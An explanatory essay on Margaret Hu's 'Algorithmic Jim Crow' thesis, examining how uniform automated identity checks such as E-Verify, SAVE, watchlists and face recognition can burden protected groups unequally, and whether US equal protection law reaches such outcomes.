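# Margaret Hu's "Algorithmic Jim Crow" and discrimination in automated identity screening

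## What does "Algorithmic Jim Crow" argue, and what prompted it?

In *Algorithmic Jim Crow* (*Fordham Law Review*, vol. 86, 2017), the American law professor Margaret Hu argues that a government can run everyone through the same database check and still exclude people along lines of race, religion and national origin. The unequal treatment comes later, from how officials build the system, read its results and act on them. Hu doubts that current American equality law would stop this.

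### Jim Crow and "separate but equal"

Jim Crow laws kept Black and white Americans apart, mostly in the South, from the late nineteenth century until the 1960s. State and city rules assigned people by race to schools, railway cars, hospital wards and cemeteries. Other laws kept most Black southerners from voting.

All of this seemed to conflict with the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868, which forbids a state to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". But the Supreme Court allowed segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896). Homer Plessy, a Louisianan of mostly European and partly African descent, had taken a seat in a whites-only railway car to challenge an 1890 state segregation law, and a detective arrested him. The justices upheld the law by seven votes to one, reasoning that separating the races did not by itself mark either one as inferior. Lawyers came to call this doctrine "separate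 but equal".

Under the "separate but equal" doctrine, facilities were rarely equal in practice, and southern states spent far less on Black schools than on white ones. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), a unanimous Supreme Court ended the doctrine for public schools, finding separate facilities inherently unequal. Judges soon applied the ruling to buses, parks and beaches. Many private restaurants and hotels in the South kept refusing Black customers until the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the voting rules largely survived until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

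### Hu and the setting in 2017

Hu came to the subject from civil rights enforcement. Hu's 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Philosophy of AI*, describes a first decade of legal work in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. According to the profile *Margaret Hu* on the repository bepress, Hu worked in the division's office for immigration-related discrimination, which handles complaints that employers treated workers unfairly while checking their right to work. Hu was teaching at Washington and Lee University when the article appeared, and is now a professor at William & Mary Law School.

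The political background was Donald Trump's promise to keep dangerous foreigners out. In 2015 he proposed a ban on Muslims entering the country. At a presidential debate in October 2016, quoted in Hu's *Digital Internment* (2020), he said the ban had "morphed" into "extreme vetting" of people from certain parts of the world. Visa applicants already had to supply extensive biographic and biometric information, as the American Bar Association's *Deference to Discrimination* points out, and experts regularly ranked the American vetting system among the toughest in the world.

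Trump signed the first travel ban order on January 27, 2017, a week after taking office. It barred nationals of seven mostly Muslim countries for 90 days. It also instructed agencies to create a uniform screening programme for immigrants, which drew less notice but which Lawfare treats as the first piece of a much larger vetting apparatus. Under that programme, officials would judge, among other things, "the applicant's likelihood of becoming a positively contributing member of society". Later versions of the order dropped this wording. According to Just Security, the purpose was to make the policy look less obviously aimed at Muslims. The clause matters to Hu's argument because every applicant would face the same question, but it was so vague that the result would depend almost entirely on which official answered it and how.

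A second order followed in March and a third version in September. *Algorithmic Jim Crow* went online five weeks later, on October 31. Within about two weeks, the Brennan Center for Justice (2017), a law and policy institute, was publicising objections from technologists and civil rights groups to an "Extreme Vetting Initiative" at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations.

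"Algorithmic Jim Crow" looks beyond visas to immigration reform proposals that would collect biometric data from all citizens, both for border security and to make database checks more accurate. In 2010, Senators Charles Schumer and Lindsey Graham proposed that every citizen or legal immigrant who wanted a job should carry a Social Security card with a biometric identifier. Their plan stopped well short of what Hu fears because it would have kept the identifier on the card and out of any central database, but it would have made an identity check a condition of working for nearly everyone. The Augusta Free Press' *W&L Law Symposium explores power of Big Data algorithms*, an announcement of a symposium at Washington and Lee in the spring of 2017, quotes Hu on "No Work" and "No Vote" lists, by which Hu means database checks that can stop a person from taking a job or casting a ballot.

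### Front end and back end

Hu's central idea is a contrast between the front end, where a rule or check applies to people, and the back end, which is what happens to them as a result.

In Hu's account, historic Jim Crow discriminated openly on the front end and claimed equality on the back end. On Plessy's railway, the conductor had to sort passengers by race before they could travel. The state claimed equality only for what followed, on the theory that one car was as good as another.

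Algorithmic Jim Crow reverses this. Everyone, citizen and noncitizen, goes through the same screening, so the process looks fair at the front end. Screening typically begins by establishing who the person is through biometrics, such as a fingerprint or iris scan, a photograph for facial recognition, or DNA. Newer tools then combine the biometric record with biographical details and profiles drawn from the internet and social media to calculate a risk. People are treated differently only at this stage, when some pass and others do not. Hu calls the result "equal but separate".

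The Department of Homeland Security uses the term "identity management" for establishing who someone is and attaching permissions to that identity. In *Digital Internment*, Hu cites "Algorithmic Jim Crow" (2017) on this point and argues that such language lets the government pursue facially neutral aims (ones whose wording mentions no race or religion) through a bureaucracy in which discrimination is hard to see.

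Hu argues that discrimination enters automated screening when people design the system, interpret its results and act on them. Designers decide which facts count as suspicious, and if they pick travel to a particular country, they also choose, knowingly or not, whom the system will flag most. Whoever reads the output has to make judgments too, such as whether two nearly matching names belong to the same person. Someone must then decide what follows from a bad result, which may be ten minutes of questions for a traveller or the loss of a job for a worker. Two people with the same score can fare very differently if officials give only one the benefit of the doubt.

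Hu expects the people who lose out to fall largely within the groups that discrimination law has traditionally protected, defined by race, colour, ethnicity, national origin, gender and religion. This is a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a rule applies to everyone but burdens one group more heavily. However, the official reason for turning someone away would be a threat assessment, a terrorism classification or an anomaly in the data, rather than any of those traits, and equal protection law gives no special protection to people whose data look odd. Hu made the same point in a 2024 article, *Critical Data Theory*, arguing that the target is suspicious data and not necessarily suspicious persons. The 2017 article therefore concludes that equality law will have to evolve.

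"Algorithmic Jim Crow" opens by warning that current vetting protocols "risk promulgating" an algorithmic form of Jim Crow. Hu does not claim to have measured a regime already in operation. Later, Hu writes more firmly that Algorithmic Jim Crow "will enable" discrimination and that the burdens "will largely fall" on familiar groups. These are still predictions, and a reader can accept that the danger is real without accepting that the outcome is settled. The role of algorithms was also disputed. Hu reports in *Digital Internment* that the Department of Homeland Security denied that extreme vetting was an algorithmic, database-driven system, though Hu thought other evidence cast doubt on the denial.

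### How well the analogy fits

The contrast is imperfect, starting with its wording. Hu reverses the phrase "separate but equal", but the Louisiana law that Plessy challenged already required "equal but separate accommodations".

A large part of Jim Crow already worked the way Hu says the algorithmic version would. The Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race, so southern legislators wrote rules that did not mention it. Poll taxes applied to rich and poor of every race, and literacy tests required every applicant to read or explain a text. Louisiana's grandfather clause of 1898 exempted a man from the state's literacy and property tests if he, his father or his grandfather had been entitled to vote at the start of 1867, before Black Louisianans could vote. The number of registered Black voters in the state fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,300 in 1900.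 In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), the Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's similar rules, partly because they did not discriminate between the races on their face.

Hu is wrong, or at least too neat, to present historic Jim Crow as a system that discriminated on the front end. Segregation did, but disfranchisement mostly worked through rules that were neutral in form. This history supports Hu's warning, because those rules removed nearly a whole group from public life with the courts' approval, and some of them lasted for more than sixty years.

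The literacy test also helps answer a common objection to arguments like Hu's. Selmi (2022), replying to legal critics of algorithms in general, argues that algorithms are likely to discriminate less than human decision-makers do. This is persuasive in the case of southern registrars, who could give a white applicant an easy passage and a Black applicant an impossible one, then grade the answers as they pleased. A machine that set and marked the same test for everyone would have taken that power away, but it would not have made the test harmless. Census-takers in 1890 counted more than half of nonwhite Americans as illiterate, against fewer than one in ten white Americans, after generations in which southern states had made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Perfectly consistent marking would have removed the registrar's prejudice but still excluded Black voters at several times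 the white rate, because the test would have reflected existing inequality.

Selmi adds that existing law can deal with such cases through disparate impact claims. Some civil rights statutes do allow these claims, but the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, which concerns Hu, generally requires proof of intent.

The analogy is also weakest on intent. The architects of Jim Crow stated their intent openly. Carter Glass, a delegate to Virginia's constitutional convention of 1901–02, told colleagues that voters had elected them precisely to discriminate. Legal segregation was also nearly total, applying to people from birth to burial, and no document would have let a Black passenger into the white car. A screening error may be unintended, an agency can find and fix it, and the person flagged can sometimes resolve it with a birth certificate. That is a large moral difference, even if the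 burden of correction falls on someone who did nothing wrong.

Hu would presumably answer that discriminatory purpose was present in 2017, given what Trump had said about Muslims. Whether those remarks taint the screening as well as the ban depends on whether the two were one programme. A 2021 National Immigration Forum paper, by a national security official who had worked on both, treats them as separable. The official urged the incoming Biden administration to rescind the bans on its first day but keep some of the vetting improvements that had come with them. *Digital Internment* instead treats extreme vetting as the programme that the ban put into effect. The official's position seems more natural for a tool such as a better fingerprint check, which has uses under any president, than for a test of someone's likely contribution to society.

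The Jim Crow comparison is also imperfect because Jim Crow took rights from citizens in their own country, while much of the vetting that prompted the article concerned foreigners seeking entry, whom governments may refuse on grounds they could never apply to citizens. A closer precedent for that vetting is the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, which barred Chinese labourers and relied on identity documents for enforcement. *Crimmigration-Counterterrorism*, Hu's companion article of the same year, traces modern immigration screening back in part to that Act. The Jim Crow comparison fits best where checks govern a citizen's access to work or voting, which is why the proposals for citizen-wide biometrics are so important to Hu's argument.

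Scholars disagreed about Jim Crow analogies before Hu's 2017 article on automated identity screening. The best-known exchange concerns prisons. Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow* (2010) described mass incarceration as a racial caste system that operates through officially colour-blind laws. James Forman Jr., a law professor and former public defender, replied in the *New York University Law Review* in 2012. He shared Alexander's alarm about incarceration but thought the analogy left out too much, including violent crime, some Black citizens' support for tougher sentences, and class differences among Black Americans. He also worried that it made people less aware of what the old Jim Crow had been.

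Forman's point about class still applies, however. Jim Crow laws put a Black surgeon and a Black farmhand in the same railway car. A wrong database result is a nuisance for someone with a passport, a lawyer and a patient employer, but it can be disastrous for someone of the same race or religion who has none of these.

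## How can a check applied to everyone exclude some groups more than others?

An automated identity check usually has four stages. A system captures details about a person, compares them with government records, turns the comparison into a flag or a score, and passes the result to someone who acts on it. Members of some groups can fare worse at each stage, even if nobody intends it.

### One person's path through a check

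Olena, a hypothetical worker, came to the United States from Ukraine as a student, became a citizen years later and then took her husband's surname. Her new employer types her name, date of birth and Social Security number into a web form.

Her name alone can cause a mismatch, because Ukrainian has its own alphabet and one official may have written "Olena" where another wrote "Elena". Hu (2016), in *Big Data Blacklisting*, an earlier article on government database checks, notes that foreign names are more often recorded in the wrong order, and that women run into mismatches because they change their names when they marry or divorce.

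The computer then looks for Olena in government records. Becoming a citizen does not reliably update every agency's records, so the Social Security Administration may still list her as a foreign student. A woman born in Ohio who never changed her name has no earlier immigration status or name to update. Hu cites a 2006 estimate that 17.8 million Social Security records, or 4.1%, had a discrepancy in name, birth date or citizenship status. Of those, 12.7 million belonged to American citizens.

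Some systems then estimate how risky a person is. The score can depend on religion or ethnicity even if designers never enter either, because data such as travel history can correlate with these protected traits and so act as proxies for them.

The effect of a false flag (a result that wrongly marks an eligible or harmless person) depends on the person as well as the system. Olena can clear one up if someone tells her about it and she has her naturalisation certificate to hand. Many citizens would struggle to do the same. The Brennan Center estimated in 2006 that 13 million had no ready access to papers proving their citizenship.

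### What unequal error rates add up to

In another invented example, a government screens 1,000,000 people under a single rule. Group A has 900,000 members and a false-flag rate of 0.1%, so the system wrongly flags 900 of them. Group B has 100,000 members and a false-flag rate of 1%, so it wrongly flags 1,000. Group B makes up a tenth of the people screened but receives about 53% of the false flags.

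The agency could truthfully report that it wrongly flags fewer than one person in 500, even though it wrongly flags one in 100 members of group B.

If another 500 people really are ineligible and the system catches all of them, 1,900 of its 2,400 flags, or 79%, are wrong. Any search for something rare has this problem, and terrorists and noncitizen voters are both rare.

### The "No Work", "No Vote", "No Citizenship" and "No Fly" lists

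"Big Data Blacklisting" gives blunt names to four kinds of government screening. The "No Work List" is E-Verify, which employers use to check that new hires may legally work. Critics at the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute were calling it that by 2008. The "No Vote List" covers two checks on voters. One is SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system for looking up immigration status. The other is the matching of new registrations against driving licence or Social Security records under the Help America Vote Act of 2002.

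Hu uses "No Citizenship List" to mean Secure Communities, which checked the fingerprints of people under arrest against immigration databases, and its successor, the Priority Enforcement Program. The No Fly List is the part of the government's terrorist watchlist that names people airlines may not carry.

The labels overstate things a little, since only the No Fly List is literally a list of banned people. An initial mismatch in E-Verify, for example, bars nobody from working. But Hu usefully distinguishes the checks by what raises suspicion. In E-Verify and the Help America Vote Act check, it is a failure to match a record, whereas in SAVE and Secure Communities it can be a match, because the record is an immigration file. Both kinds of check can flag a naturalised citizen, while most people born in the country have no immigration file to match.

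### Work: E-Verify

When a new hire's details do not match Social Security or immigration records, E-Verify issues a "tentative nonconfirmation". The worker then has eight federal working days to contact the relevant agency. If the problem remains, the system issues a final nonconfirmation and the employer may dismiss the worker. When Hu wrote, workers had no formal way to appeal.

E-Verify offers some of the clearest official evidence of unequal error. Westat, a research company under government contract, took workers whom the system eventually confirmed and estimated how many had first received a mismatch. Its December 2009 report gave these rates:

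| Status of worker | Wrongful initial mismatches |
|---|---|
| Native-born citizens | 0.1% |
| Lawful permanent residents | 1% |
| Foreign-born citizens | 3.2% |
| Other noncitizens with permission to work | 5.3% |

A foreign-born citizen was thus about 32 times as likely as a native-born one to get a wrongful mismatch, a much wider gap than in the invented example. Hu also gives a figure of 98 times, but it is based on Westat's 2007 report, not the 2009 rates.

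Westat's method probably understates the problem because it doesn't count lawful workers who gave up. Some may not have known they had anything to contest. In one evaluation, 98% of employers said they always told workers about a mismatch, but only 58% of the affected workers remembered being told, and only 28% of their files held a signed copy of the notice.

However, Hu goes too far in saying that employers may have denied work to as many as 189,000 authorised people. That number covers every new hire whose case ended unresolved in fiscal 2009, and many of them presumably had no right to work.

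Error rates have since fallen. Written testimony published by Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee cites a 2012 Westat study that put wrongful mismatches at 0.3% overall and 0.2% for citizens. Forum Together reports that the government's own figure for fiscal 2017 was 0.15% of all checks. None of these figures separates naturalised from native-born citizens, so they don't show whether the old gap has closed.

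Jenks, who defended E-Verify in testimony to the same House committee, reported that it checked 21.3 million new hires in the first half of fiscal 2025 and cleared 97.8% of them almost at once. If the 2017 error rate still held, those checks would have produced about 32,000 wrongful mismatches. Jenks blames most errors on employers who mistype data and workers who have not reported a change of name. That may be right, but the burden is still uneven because some groups change their names, or have them misspelled, far more often than others.

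The process for correcting a mismatch can also fail. A government notice reproduced in AILA's *E‑Verify Alert Regarding Mismatch Case Issue* (2025) warned employers about a fault affecting cases from April 9 to May 5 of that year. Some workers may have received a final nonconfirmation even after going to a Social Security office to fix the mismatch. The notice told employers not to dismiss anyone because of that result.

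The government has a real problem to solve. The Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification* estimates that more than nine million unauthorised immigrants are in the labour force, and only 14% of employers used E-Verify as of June 2025. But E-Verify is weakest against the people it is meant to catch, because, as Jenks concedes, someone who uses a real citizen's identity can pass.

### Voting: SAVE

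SAVE began as a way for benefits offices to check immigrants' status. A few states, starting with Florida and Colorado in 2012, got permission to use it on voter rolls. They first had to find registered voters who had once shown immigration papers at a driving licence office, so they mainly checked people with an immigration history.

In 2025 the Trump administration turned the federal SAVE system into what PolitiFact describes as a national citizenship lookup tool. It now also draws on Social Security data, and states can upload their entire voter rolls. This made the check more equal in form, because native-born voters now go through it too. The result is close to the "equal but separate" pattern that Hu predicted.

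Texas ran its roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced 2,724 possible noncitizens in October 2025. The secretary of state told counties to send letters demanding proof of citizenship and to remove voters who did not answer. The Texas Tribune then found that SAVE had wrongly flagged at least 87 voters across 29 counties. All three people it flagged in Duval County were citizens. The true number of errors could be higher because county officials suspected there were more, and a citizen who never opens the letter looks the same in the records as a noncitizen who ignores it.

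Elsewhere, the Department of Homeland Security had to correct results it had sent to five states, according to *What Is the SAVE System?* by the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center. The group also reports that secretaries of state warned the department in December 2025 that older Americans, naturalised citizens, and married women who had changed their names were most at risk of being falsely flagged.

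The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department had lowered SAVE's accuracy target from 99% to 97%, and that measured accuracy had fallen from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. These figures measure how often staff reached the right answer in manual reviews, which most voters' records never need, so they do not show that SAVE wrongly flags 2% of citizens. Mistakes in manual review are still serious because it is supposed to catch the computer's errors.

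Voter purges also affected eligible voters before the overhaul. Ahead of the 2024 election, Alabama made 3,251 voters inactive after comparing its rolls with a list of people who had once held noncitizen identification numbers. According to Protect Democracy's *The SAVE tool, explained*, at least 2,074 of them, nearly two-thirds, were eligible. The comparison flagged eligible voters because everyone who naturalises after living in the country as an immigrant has had such a number.

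The government argues that noncitizens may not vote in federal elections and that states need a way to find those on the rolls. Some county officials found that clerks had registered people who had ticked a box saying they were not citizens. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, said in late 2025 that several thousand noncitizens were enrolled. But when NPR asked whether these were confirmed or only possible cases, the department declined to comment (*Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*, 2025).

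No official figures break down SAVE's false flags by race or country of birth, so nobody can yet give a rate comparable to Westat's. But the Alabama figures and local officials' accounts make it very likely that naturalised citizens receive far more than their share of false flags.

### Arrest and air travel

Secure Communities sent fingerprints from local jails to the Federal Bureau of Investigation and then to immigration databases. A fingerprint can identify the right person and still lead to the wrong result, because the file attached to it may predate the person's naturalisation. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) acknowledged this fault in its databases.

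Hu cites an estimate that ICE had apprehended about 3,600 citizens through the programme by April 2011. That estimate is uncertain because researchers extrapolated it from a sample of 375 people, six (1.6%) of whom were citizens. ICE's own records provide a firmer number, showing that the agency issued detainers against 834 citizens from fiscal 2008 to 2012. A detainer asks a jail to hold someone for immigration officers.

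The No Fly List grew from 16 names before the attacks of September 11, 2001, to nearly 600 by that December. Hu's article puts it at about 550,000 names in 2012 but also cites a news story from that year with a figure of 21,000. The larger number is probably the size of the wider watchlist. The case for having such lists is strong, since the CIA knew about two of the September 11 hijackers before the attacks but failed to put them on a watchlist in time.

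It is much harder to tell how fairly officials choose the names, because the government does not publish the list or a breakdown by religion or ethnicity. In 2023 the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, examined a leaked copy from 2019 and judged more than 98% of about 1.5 million entries to be Muslim names. Many entries are aliases or alternative spellings, so the list covers fewer people than entries, and the analysis cannot show how many of those people belong on it. It does suggest that people with Muslim names are the most likely to share a name with someone on the list.

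Correcting a mistake is also harder than with E-Verify. Until 2015, a traveller who complained got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. Under the revised procedure, they may get notice and a partial summary of the reasons, but they get no live hearing and no guaranteed access to the evidence.

### Predicting who will be dangerous

ICE's Extreme Vetting Initiative was meant to predict what people would do, which is much harder than looking up a record. In the summer of 2017, the agency told contractors that it wanted software to search social media and other sources and judge whether a visitor would contribute to society, a test taken from the January travel ban order. The software was also supposed to predict whether someone intended to commit a crime or a terrorist act, and to produce at least 10,000 leads for investigators each year.

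In November, 54 computer scientists, engineers and other experts wrote to the Department of Homeland Security to object. They argued that no method could measure these traits reliably. Nobody had defined what it meant to contribute to society, so developers would have to use proxies. Terrorist acts by visitors are also so rare that software has few examples to learn from, and even a very accurate model would mostly flag harmless people. The quota made this worse because it required thousands of leads no matter how few visitors were dangerous.

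ICE dropped the automated prediction plan in May 2018 after concluding that no existing software could do the job, and decided to pay a contractor for human analysts instead. The episode confirms Hu's concern about what officials wanted to build, but it also shows that technical criticism could stop them, at least when the plan was this ambitious.

Social media vetting has expanded. Since 2019 most visa applicants have had to list the accounts they used in the previous five years. In June 2025 the State Department told foreign students to make their profiles public so that officers could look for hostility towards the United States, and in December it extended the requirement to skilled workers on H-1B visas. Also in December, border officials proposed collecting five years of social media history from visitors who do not need a visa.

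The State Department argues that every visa decision is a national security decision. A public post supporting a terrorist group is plainly relevant to that decision. But "hostility" has no agreed test, so without a right answer to compare decisions against, no one can calculate an error rate. Judging a sarcastic remark in Arabic or Urdu also depends on translation, unlike judging one in English. The government has not published refusals based on social media by religion or ethnicity, so any disparity remains unmeasured.

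### Faces at the border

A federal rule has let border officers photograph nearly all noncitizens entering and leaving the country since December 26, 2025, including young children and most Canadians, whom earlier rules exempted. In November 2025, the immigration service proposed taking biometrics from almost everyone connected with an immigration application, including citizens who sponsor a relative.

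Face recognition software turns each photograph into a string of numbers and measures how similar two strings are. If the similarity passes a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false match occurs when the system links photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to link two photographs of the same person.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests commercial algorithms for both errors. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a NIST presentation, gives results for one algorithm from 2023. At the same threshold, it falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72, a more than two-hundredfold difference. These are extremes from a single product, and the comparisons were between people of the same sex, age group and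 country.

Who suffers from a false match depends on the task. When a gate compares a traveller with a passport photograph, a false match lets an impostor through but doesn't immediately harm honest travellers. They are more likely to suffer from a false non-match, which sends them to an officer. When a system searches for a traveller's face in a watchlist, a false match can make her a suspect, and the risk grows with the number of photographs that resemble her.

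Grother illustrates this with made-up numbers. A database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The software confuses two people from the first group once in 100,000 comparisons, and two people from the second once in ten million. Searching for 1,000 new people from each group produces about 200 false alarms for the smaller group and eight for the larger.

False matches vary between groups even with good photographs, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, so better cameras will not remove the difference. One possible cause is that developers trained the software on too few faces from a particular group. Developers can reduce the gap, and some have. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites six suppliers whose search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches in NIST's 2019 tests, and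 says that some of them supply the federal government. The association is a trade group with an interest in this conclusion, but the finding is evidence against the claim that face recognition must discriminate. The choice of matching software matters a great deal at American airports because, as Grother notes, different cameras there feed a common matching service.

Officials also have good reason to want the technology. A fraudster can blend two people's faces into one passport photograph so that both can travel on it, and a live comparison at the border offers a better chance of catching the fraud. People are worse than software at comparing strangers' faces, especially when they are tired, rushed or looking at faces from a group they rarely see.

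For the same reason, human review is a weak safeguard against a false match. The clearest known cases come from policing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

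## Would equal protection law stop such screening?

According to Westat's figures, E-Verify wrongly flagged foreign-born citizens about 32 times as often as native-born ones. Under Supreme Court precedent, that gap alone would not make the system unconstitutional. A challenger would also have to show that officials acted at least partly because they wanted the unequal result.

### When a neutral rule breaks the Constitution

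Judges apply strict scrutiny to laws that divide people by race. The government must show a compelling reason for such a law, and the law may go no further than that reason requires. Few laws meet this standard. A law that divides people by income, occupation or most other traits needs only a rational link to a legitimate purpose, and judges uphold most of these laws.

The Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause applies to the states, but federal agencies run most of the screening that concerns Hu. In *Bolling v. Sharpe* (1954), a school segregation case from Washington, D.C., the Supreme Court held the federal government to much the same standard under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Both amendments protect "persons", so they also cover noncitizens living in the country.

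The main obstacle to Hu's argument is *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police force failed a verbal test at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a racially disproportionate impact alone does not make a rule unconstitutional, and that a challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose.

In *Arlington Heights* (1977), the Supreme Court explained how to prove a discriminatory purpose. A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for housing that would probably have been racially mixed. The Court said judges could consider whether the decision affected some races more than others, what led up to it, whether officials departed from their usual procedure, and what they said. The challengers lost because they hadn't proved that race motivated the refusal. Even a challenger who proves that race was a motive can lose if the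 government shows it would have made the same decision anyway.

Under equal protection law, knowing that a policy will disadvantage a group does not amount to a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court upheld the law because legislators, though they knew it would disadvantage women, had acted "in spite of" that effect and not "because of" it. By the same reasoning, the government could keep running E-Verify after reading Westat's report and still have no discriminatory purpose.

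Courts can strike down a neutrally worded rule if the challenger proves that it was meant to discriminate. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), the Supreme Court struck down a clause of Alabama's 1901 constitution that took the vote from people convicted of certain minor crimes. The constitution's drafters had openly said they meant to establish white supremacy.

The case closest to Hu's "back end" is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required permits for laundries in wooden buildings, and its supervisors turned down some 200 Chinese applicants while letting about 80 non-Chinese owners keep operating. The Court found that officials had applied a fair-looking law unconstitutionally. An officer who waved white travellers through and detained Muslim travellers with the same risk score would be doing much the same thing. Existing law therefore already forbids part of what Hu describes, although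 violations may be hard to prove. It covers less of the discrimination that enters through a system's design, because nobody may have treated two similar people differently.

### Hu's argument about the gap

Hu argues that automated screening would sort people by threat assessments or by data that suggest "perceived foreignness or dangerousness", neither of which is a protected category. The unequal burden therefore "may survive judicial review", even if it falls mostly on protected groups.

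This is mostly right as an account of the doctrine, but the "may" is important because an unprotected label does not defeat a claim if the challenger can show that officials chose it to exclude a protected group, as in *Hunter*. A designer who added "perceived foreignness" to a model would be in legal trouble if an email showed that the purpose was to keep out Pakistanis, but probably not if the designer added it because it seemed to predict fraud.

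The abstract of "Algorithmic Jim Crow" says that equality law must change but doesn't offer judges a new test. Hu's companion article, "Crimmigration-Counterterrorism", offers more a direction for research than a rule a court could use. Its title is Hu's name for the merging of crime, immigration and counterterrorism policy. The article concludes that litigation over such policies, together with Critical Theory (scholarship that looks for the power relations behind apparently neutral rules), "may suggest legal avenues" against discriminatory vetting.

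Judges give the government more room on immigration than on almost anything else. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court let officials keep out a Belgian Marxist because they had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), it said that Congress regularly makes rules for noncitizens that would be unacceptable if applied to citizens. If a check on workers or voters becomes part of immigration control or counterterrorism, the government can argue for similar deference.

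### Trump v. Hawaii

The Supreme Court upheld the third version of the travel ban by five votes to four in June 2018, eight months after Hu's article appeared. By then the ban restricted entry from seven countries, five of them with Muslim majorities.

The majority held that immigration law gave the president the power to suspend entry. It agreed to consider Trump's remarks about Muslims when deciding the constitutional claim, but said the policy would stand if it could reasonably be understood to rest on some legitimate ground. It found such a ground in national security. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the order did not mention religion and followed a review of every country's information-sharing.

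That review resembles Hu's "equal but separate" pattern, applied to countries instead of people. Officials measured every government against one baseline for identity documents and security information, then restricted nationals of countries that did not meet it. They also used discretion in applying the results. Iraq failed the baseline but was exempted from the general ban, while Somalia broadly met the information-sharing standard and still faced restrictions.

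Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that a reasonable observer would see hostility to Muslims as the main motive. *Digital Internment* recounts that she also found "stark parallels" with *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Court upheld the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Roberts rejected the comparison but also declared *Korematsu* wrong.

Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent is closer to Hu's concern with consequences. Breyer asked whether officials were granting the exemptions and waivers that the order promised, because without them the ban would look like a Muslim ban rather than a security measure. In the first month, the State Department approved two waivers for 6,555 eligible applicants. Breyer would have sent the case back for more evidence.

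In *Digital Internment*, Hu argues that the Court asked whether a president may keep foreigners out to protect the country, when it should have asked whether security was the real reason. The Court also never decided whether extreme vetting was constitutional. Hu regards such vetting as a surveillance system that affects both citizens and noncitizens. Hu compares the ruling to *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), which upheld a wartime curfew on people of Japanese ancestry and prepared the way for *Korematsu* a year later.

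The essay also goes further than the 2017 abstract on what should change. Hu wants courts to examine whether a security justification is a pretext and to defer less when the government offers no compelling evidence. Hu's aim is "a test that is not dependent upon the verdict of history". But Hu doesn't say how a court would obtain evidence that the government keeps secret.

*Trump v. Hawaii* is consistent with Hu's prediction but does not confirm it. The ban named nationalities openly and used no individual risk score. It applied mainly to foreigners abroad, whose constitutional claims are weak. The justices also treated the constitutional claim as one about religious favouritism under the First Amendment, not equal protection. Hu's own response weakens the case as proof, because the Court never examined the vetting system and so did not show how it would rule on it. The case does show that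 a president's repeated public statements about a religion may not be enough to defeat an immigration order.

A 2020 ruling comes closer to testing the prediction. Challengers argued that ending DACA, a programme protecting people brought to the country illegally as children, discriminated against Latinos. Eight justices rejected the equal protection claim. Roberts wrote that Latinos make up a large share of unauthorised immigrants, so one would expect any broad change in immigration relief to affect them most. Courts could use the same reasoning to excuse many database results. The challengers still won the case, because the administration had not properly explained its decision.

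A security purpose does not always defeat an equal protection claim either. In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), a federal appeals court revived a suit by Muslims who said that police had spied on them because of their religion, even though the city claimed it was preventing terrorism. But those plaintiffs alleged that police had explicitly targeted a faith, and a risk score can let a government single out members of a faith without doing that.

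### Is intent the wrong question?

Huq (2019) argues in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* that constitutional doctrine is poorly suited to algorithms in policing, bail and sentencing. Courts look for a bad motive or an explicit racial classification, and an algorithm can deepen racial inequality without either. Chicago police, for example, used eight data points to rank people by their risk of involvement in a shooting. Race was not one of them, but critics soon complained that the list directed police attention disproportionately at African American men. Huq would judge such a tool by the net burden it places on a racial minority and by its long-term effect on racial inequality.

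Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, add that complex models make it hard to infer what any person intended. For example, a lender's model might learn from shopping habits and neighbourhoods without anyone knowing which combination of them served as a proxy for race.

This criticism is convincing for models that learn their own patterns, but less so for much of the screening Hu discusses, in which people choose a country, write a matching rule or set a quota, and often leave records of why. In the contracting documents for its Extreme Vetting Initiative, ICE stated what it wanted to predict. The harder problem with these systems is that a sincere wish to catch fraud or terrorism can produce the same unequal result as prejudice, but the Constitution treats the two motives very differently.

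### Can a model use race to become fairer?

Most designers leave race out of their algorithms. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, argue that this can make Black people worse off, because the remaining data act as proxies for race. Removing every proxy won't work either, since nearly all useful inputs correlate with race.

Yang and Dobbie propose two alternatives. The first includes race when training the model, so that the statistical effect of race is not attributed to other factors, such as a person's arrest record. It then assigns everyone the same value for race when making predictions. The second trains the model only on white people's records and applies it to everyone. Using data from New York City's pretrial system, Yang and Dobbie found that both methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms.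 They consider both methods lawful because nobody's prediction depends on their own race.

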